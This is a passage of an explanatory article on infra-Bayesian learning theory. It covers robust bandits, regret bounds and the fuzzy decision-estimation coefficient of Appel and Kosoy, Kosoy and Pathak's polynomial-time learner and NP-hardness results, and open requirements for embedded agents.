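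With a finite number of arms, robust bandits reduce to the well-studied adversarial bandit problem, in which an opponent chooses the rewards freely, and known algorithms achieve regret of the order of $\sqrt{T}$. The dials have infinitely many positions, so a learner must use the connection between arms that the hypotheses describe. Kosoy's thesis covers hypotheses that consist of linear constraints on the average outcome. Her algorithm uses the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty. It plays the arm with the best guarantee under the most favourable hypothesis that still fits the data, and if the arm disappoints, the learner can rule some hypotheses out. The regret is at most of the order of

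$$Z^2\Big(\frac{1}{\sin}+1\Big)R\,\sqrt{W\,T}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. $Z$ is the number of dimensions of the hypothesis class and $W$ the number of dimensions of the constraints. $R$ is a kind of condition number, a measure of how much small errors grow in a calculation. The bound does not depend on how many arms or outcomes there are.

The remaining factor, written here as $\sin$, measures the angle at which the constraint meets the edge of the set of possible outcomes. Suppose the factor for the first dial were 1 instead of 0.6. At (1,0) the average of $u$ would be 1, the constraint would touch the disc at a single point, and the guaranteed reward would be 0. If the average of $u$ were 0.99, the guarantee would be about −0.14, so an error of 0.01 in the average would lower the guarantee by about 14 times that amount. The bound becomes useless as the angle approaches zero.

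No algorithm can improve on the growth with $\sqrt{T}$, because it is unavoidable even for slot machines with fixed odds. With $K$ machines and rewards between −1 and 1, every algorithm has a regret of at least $\tfrac{1}{10}\sqrt{KT}$ after $T$ pulls for some odds. For ten machines and a million pulls, this is about 316.

### Which classes can be learned

Appel and Kosoy asked more generally which classes of imprecise hypotheses an agent can learn. Their answer, presented at the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), extends the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had introduced for ordinary hypotheses. In each round, a learner has an estimate $\overline{M}$ of how its actions lead to outcomes. A good choice should either earn a high reward or produce information that separates the hypotheses. The coefficient measures how much regret the learner must risk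 on hypotheses that its choice would not distinguish from the estimate.

Imprecise hypotheses require a different idea of what it means to tell two things apart. If the learner estimates that a coin lands heads with a probability of exactly 0.4, the hypothesis "between 0.3 and 0.45" could have produced everything that the estimate predicts. The distance from the estimate to the hypothesis should therefore be zero. Appel and Kosoy use

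$$D(\Psi \to \Phi) = \max_{\mu\in\Psi}\ \min_{\nu\in\Phi}\ D(\mu,\nu)$$

which is zero whenever the set $\Psi$ lies inside the set $\Phi$. For $D$ they take the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how easily samples distinguish two distributions. Their fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient is

$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{H},\overline{M}) = \min_{p}\ \max_{\mu}\ \Big\{\ \mathbb{E}\big[V_M - f^{\overline{M}}(a)\big]\ :\ \mathbb{E}\big[D^2(\overline{M}(a)\to M(a))\big]\le \varepsilon^2\ \Big\}$$

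The learner draws its action $a$ at random from $p$. An opponent spreads weights $\mu$, which may add up to less than 1, over the hypotheses $M$. $V_M$ is the best reward that $M$ guarantees, and $f^{\overline{M}}(a)$ is the reward that the estimate $\overline{M}$ predicts for $a$. The cutoff is gradual because the weights can total less than 1. For example, the opponent can give a weight of one half to a hypothesis at squared distance $2\varepsilon^2$ from the estimate, so that hypothesis still contributes half of its regret.

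The estimates come from a prediction market, an idea that Appel and Kosoy trace partly to logical induction. The market has one bettor for each hypothesis and, like Kosoy's 2017 forecaster, allows the bettors as a group no profit. The forecasts must therefore come to agree with every true hypothesis, but they can still be too optimistic. For example, if a true hypothesis guarantees at least 0.7 from some arm and the arm in fact pays 0.8, the market can keep forecasting 0.9 without contradicting the hypothesis. To prevent this, Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever the forecasts exceed the real rewards.

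For a finite class, these pieces combine into the bound

$$R_T \le 2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{H}) + \sqrt{T}\Big(2\sqrt{\ln 2}+\sqrt{2\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}}\Big) + 2T\delta, \qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}}$$

where $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{H})$ is the coefficient for the worst estimate, $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the estimates fail, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the class has a thousand hypotheses, the coefficient equals $\varepsilon$, and $\delta$ is one in a million. Over a million rounds, the regret is at most about 16,200, or 1.6 percent of the maximum reward. With a million hypotheses, the figure rises only to about 17,600.

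Appel and Kosoy call a class learnable if some algorithm has regret of order at most $T^p$, with $p$ below 1, for every hypothesis in it. If the learner can estimate well enough, a class is learnable exactly when the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$. The theorem doesn't settle how slowly regret can grow for a learnable class, because there is a gap between the upper and lower bounds, and the lower bound doesn't apply to the best-behaved classes.

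| How the coefficient shrinks | Regret the algorithm achieves, apart from estimation costs | Regret that no algorithm can avoid |
|---|---|---|
| As $\varepsilon$ | $T^{1/2}$ | The theorem gives no bound |
| As $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| As $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ | $T^{5/6}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |

In the middle row, the regret over a million rounds could lie anywhere between about 1,000 and 32,000, ignoring constants.

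Appel and Kosoy applied the theory to two cases. For linear robust bandits, they reduced the factor $Z^2$ in Kosoy's bound to $Z$. The other case is closer to reinforcement learning. The agent plays $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each in an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions, and a hypothesis specifies each transition only partly. The regret is at most of order $\sqrt{H^2S^3AT}$, whereas the earlier bound of Tian and colleagues grows as $T^{2/3}$. After allowing for the different scales of reward and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower only when $T$ exceeds $S^7A$, which is 100 million episodes for ten states and ten actions. The algorithm must also solve an optimisation problem over the whole class of hypotheses in every round, and Appel and Kosoy did not try to make it efficient.

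Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studied a similar question for prediction, where the learner may predict several labels at once. A prediction is correct if it includes the right label and the true hypothesis allows every label in it. For example, if the true hypothesis is that a tail follows every head, the learner may predict "heads or tails" after a tail, but making that prediction after a head is a mistake even though a tail follows. Kosoy proved that, for any class of such hypotheses, the best achievable number of mistakes over $N$ rounds is constant, grows as $\sqrt{N}$, or grows as $N$, up to logarithmic factors. In the last case, the learner never improves much.

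### A learner that runs in polynomial time

None of these bounds limits the computation a learner needs, although Kosoy's argument about embedded agents starts from their limited computing power. Kosoy and Pathak addressed this in October 2026. They count a learner as efficient if its running time grows polynomially with $T$ and with the size of the problem's description, and its regret is at most a polynomial in that size times $T^{1-\alpha}$ for some fixed $\alpha > 0$. Requiring only that regret grow more slowly than $T$ would not be enough, because any slow learner could meet that requirement by delaying its long computations until the history was long enough for their running time to count as polynomial in $T$.

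Their main result covers a version of Kosoy's linear setting in which the arms form a ball, the outcomes form a ball, and the reward is linear. Each hypothesis requires the average outcome $y$ of arm $x$ to satisfy

$$Cy + Bx + d = 0$$

for some matrices $B$ and $C$ and a vector $d$ that the learner doesn't know. A number $S$ limits how close the constraint may come to only touching the edge of the outcome ball. The two dials are an example.

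Their first algorithm represents each round by the vector $w = (1,x,y)$. Under the true hypothesis, the vectors for the average outcomes of all arms lie in one flat subspace, which the learner has to find. The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball containing the vectors it considers possible. The ellipsoid starts as a small ball and grows in the directions of the outcomes the learner observes. The learner uses an ellipsoid because individual outcomes are noisy. If it could observe averages directly, it could instead add a direction to its estimate of the subspace whenever an average fell outside.

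The algorithm divides the rounds into blocks of length $n$ and plays one arm throughout each block. If the ellipsoid contains no possible outcome for some arm, the learner plays that arm, because it knows too little about it. Otherwise it plays the arm whose worst outcome inside the ellipsoid is best. This choice is optimistic, because the adversary may be able to produce worse outcomes that the learner has not yet seen. At the end of the block, the learner averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside the ellipsoid, the learner stretches the ellipsoid towards it.

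The regret comes from two sources. Each stretch enlarges the ellipsoid so much that only about $\log n$ of them can happen, but a block that ends with one may cost up to the order of $n$. In every other block, the average outcome was one that the learner had allowed for. Averages over $n$ rounds have errors of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so such a block costs about $\sqrt{n}$, and there are at most $T/n$ of them. The total is of the order of

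$$n\log n + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}}$$

which is smallest, apart from logarithms, when $n$ is about $T^{2/3}$. The regret then grows as $T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds, the blocks have 10,000 rounds each. The learner may never discover the whole subspace, but it doesn't need the directions that the adversary never uses.

This algorithm wastes time because it finishes every block, even when the first few outcomes already show that the arm is not what the learner expected. The improved version has no sharp boundary. It scores each arm by

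$$U(x) = \min_{y \in D}\big[\,r(x,y) + \lambda\,w^{\top}V^{-1}w\,\big]$$

where the matrix $V$ describes the ellipsoid. The second term is a penalty that is small for outcomes the learner has seen evidence for and large for outcomes far from the ellipsoid. The learner plays the arm with the highest score and recalculates the average outcome after every round. It ends the block as soon as the length of the block times $w^{\top}V^{-1}w$, calculated for that average, reaches 1. A very surprising arm gets only a few rounds, while an arm that behaves as expected can continue for a long time. There are about $\log T$ blocks, each costing about $\lambda$, plus a cost of about $1/\lambda$ in every round. Setting $\lambda$ to $\sqrt{T}$ gives a regret of the order of $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithms. For a million rounds, $\lambda$ is 1,000, and both kinds of cost are about ten times lower than before.

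The learner still has to find the arm with the highest score, where each arm's score is a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak use duality, a standard technique, to rewrite this minimisation as a maximisation. This leaves a single maximisation with six quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the arms and outcomes have. Such problems can be very hard in general, but Daniel Bienstock proved that they can be solved in polynomial time, to any required accuracy, if the number of constraints is fixed and one of them defines a bounded ellipsoid. Solving each problem to within $1/T$ adds at most 1 to the total regret.

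Kosoy and Pathak say they proved the $T^{2/3}$ bound and the hardness results mostly themselves, and that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved the bound to $\sqrt{T}$. AI models also drafted the appendix proofs, which Kosoy and Pathak revised over several rounds. Other researchers have had little time to check the results.

### Small changes that make the problem intractable

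The setting with two balls appears to be near the limit of what an efficient learner can handle. Kosoy and Pathak first show that an efficient learner could also be used for planning, which means finding the best arm when the hypothesis is known. A planner can simulate the learner, play the adversary's part according to the known hypothesis, and then choose at random one of the arms the learner played. If the learner has low regret over enough rounds, this arm is probably close to the best. So if planning is NP-hard, no efficient learner exists unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm, which few theorists believe.

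Planning becomes NP-hard if the arms form a cube instead of a ball. The hard case has a network of points joined by lines, with a dial for each point that can be set from −1 to 1. Each line has one reading, and the hypothesis fixes its average as the difference between the dials at the line's two ends, divided by four times the number of lines. As with the two dials, the learner's reward is another number that the adversary makes as low as it can, and readings farther from zero leave the adversary less room. The best setting is therefore a corner of the cube, with every dial at 1 or −1, chosen so that as many lines as possible join opposite settings. Finding it is MAX-CUT, a classic NP-hard problem. A cube with 100 dials has only 200 faces but $2^{100}$ corners.

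MAX-CUT also makes planning hard if the arms form a ball but the outcomes form a simplex, the set of lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. A simplex has corners, and Kosoy and Pathak regard the smoothness of the balls as crucial to their algorithm. But corners alone do not make the problem hard. If the arms form a simplex and the outcomes a ball, the learner only has to consider the simplex's few corners, and a standard bandit algorithm works.

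Another extension lets the coefficients of the outcome depend on the arm, while arms and outcomes still form balls. The resulting problem is NP-hard even in examples where each hypothesis fixes the average outcome of every arm, so the difficulty does not come from the adversary. Kosoy's 2024 framework includes these constraints, so a computationally efficient learner may not exist even though the framework's regret bound limits how much data a learner needs.

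Kosoy and Pathak also prove that learning can be hard even when planning is easy, given the usual assumptions about NP. In their example, which is outside the setting with two balls, an arm is a group of $k$ people chosen from $n$. Each hypothesis specifies a hidden group whose members all know each other, so anyone who knows the hypothesis can plan by choosing that group. In every round, the adversary can show the learner the same complete list of who knows whom, and the reward is the share of pairs in the chosen group who know each other. The list is consistent with every group of $k$ mutual acquaintances, so it doesn't reveal which one the hypothesis specifies. To earn the guaranteed reward of 1, the learner has to find such a group, which is the NP-hard problem known as CLIQUE.

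### What an embedded agent would need

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* sets out requirements for the prior of an agent with limited computing power. The prior should favour simple hypotheses and be rich enough to include sophisticated models of the real world. The agent should be able to find a nearly optimal policy for each hypothesis in a feasible time and, if there are no traps, to learn efficiently with a good regret bound. Kosoy suspected in 2023 that efficient learning was a stronger requirement than feasible planning, and the hidden group example confirms this for robust bandits.

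The new results meet these requirements only in part. Kosoy and Pathak's learner is efficient, but its hypotheses are linear equations, and it doesn't favor simple ones. Appel and Kosoy's prediction market could favor them, because each bettor's initial wealth works like a prior weight, but their theorem gives all the hypotheses the same initial wealth. Their framework can express very general laws, but its algorithm isn't efficient.

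Robust bandits also lack memory. A hypothesis connects the outcome of a round only to the arm played in that round, so it cannot express that a box stays where a robot left it. Appel and Kosoy include memory by treating a whole episode as one round, but the environment resets after each episode, which does not happen to a real agent. Their regret bound also grows with the number of states, which is enormous in any realistic world. For example, twenty objects with ten possible positions each have $10^{20}$ joint states.

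Kosoy therefore wants a language for building large hypotheses out of small parts. It would describe the twenty objects separately and combine the descriptions, and an agent would plan with the parts instead of listing every state. AIXI uses arbitrary computer programs as its language. These can combine anything, but a program may run for an astronomical time or never stop. Adding a time limit doesn't help much, perhaps because the limit has nothing to do with how programs fit together. In 2023 she named three starting points.

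- Compositional polytope-MDPs have two operations. One puts together parts of the world that don't affect each other, and the other stacks slow processes on top of fast ones. An agent can compute the best policy in a time that grows polynomially with the length of the description. Regret bounds and an imprecise version were still to come.
- String machines build automata out of diagrams. Without restrictions they can express any computation, so the task is to find restrictions that keep them both useful and feasible.
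- Infra-Bayesian logic replaces the sets of ordinary logic with infradistributions, which suits laws that leave things open. Technical difficulties had kept Kosoy from fully defining its higher-order version.

The hidden group shows a difficulty for the first of these. Its hypotheses are short and easy to plan for, but learning them is infeasible, so a language has to make both learning and planning easy.

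It isn't certain that any language can do this. In reply to Matolcsi, Kosoy argued that a universal prior over programs with limited resources "almost" works already, and that it is intractable only because P presumably differs from NP. She also pointed out that simple deep learning algorithms perform well in many domains, and she expected a mathematical explanation of this based on such a prior. She thinks it plausible that networks such as transformers, the design behind today's language models, already learn with one. But she gives this research less priority, partly because many academics already pursue it and partly because a breakthrough could make AI systems more capable.

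Other learners are the hardest part of the environment. Kosoy and Pathak still describe the grain of truth problem as open, despite progress with reflective oracles. Robust hypotheses make it less pressing, because a true but partial description of the other learner is enough for a regret bound. Of the two kinds of multi-agent guarantee that Kosoy asked for in 2023, this provides a lower limit on each agent's reward but not convergence to an equilibrium.

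The lower limit can be very low. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the example of the two copies, a learner whose hypothesis allows its opponent any move is guaranteed 0 per round by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Two such learners can defect forever with no regret, although mutual cooperation would have given each of them 3 per round. The hypothesis that the opponent repeats the learner's last move would raise the limit, but a robust bandit cannot represent a hypothesis that links one round to the next.
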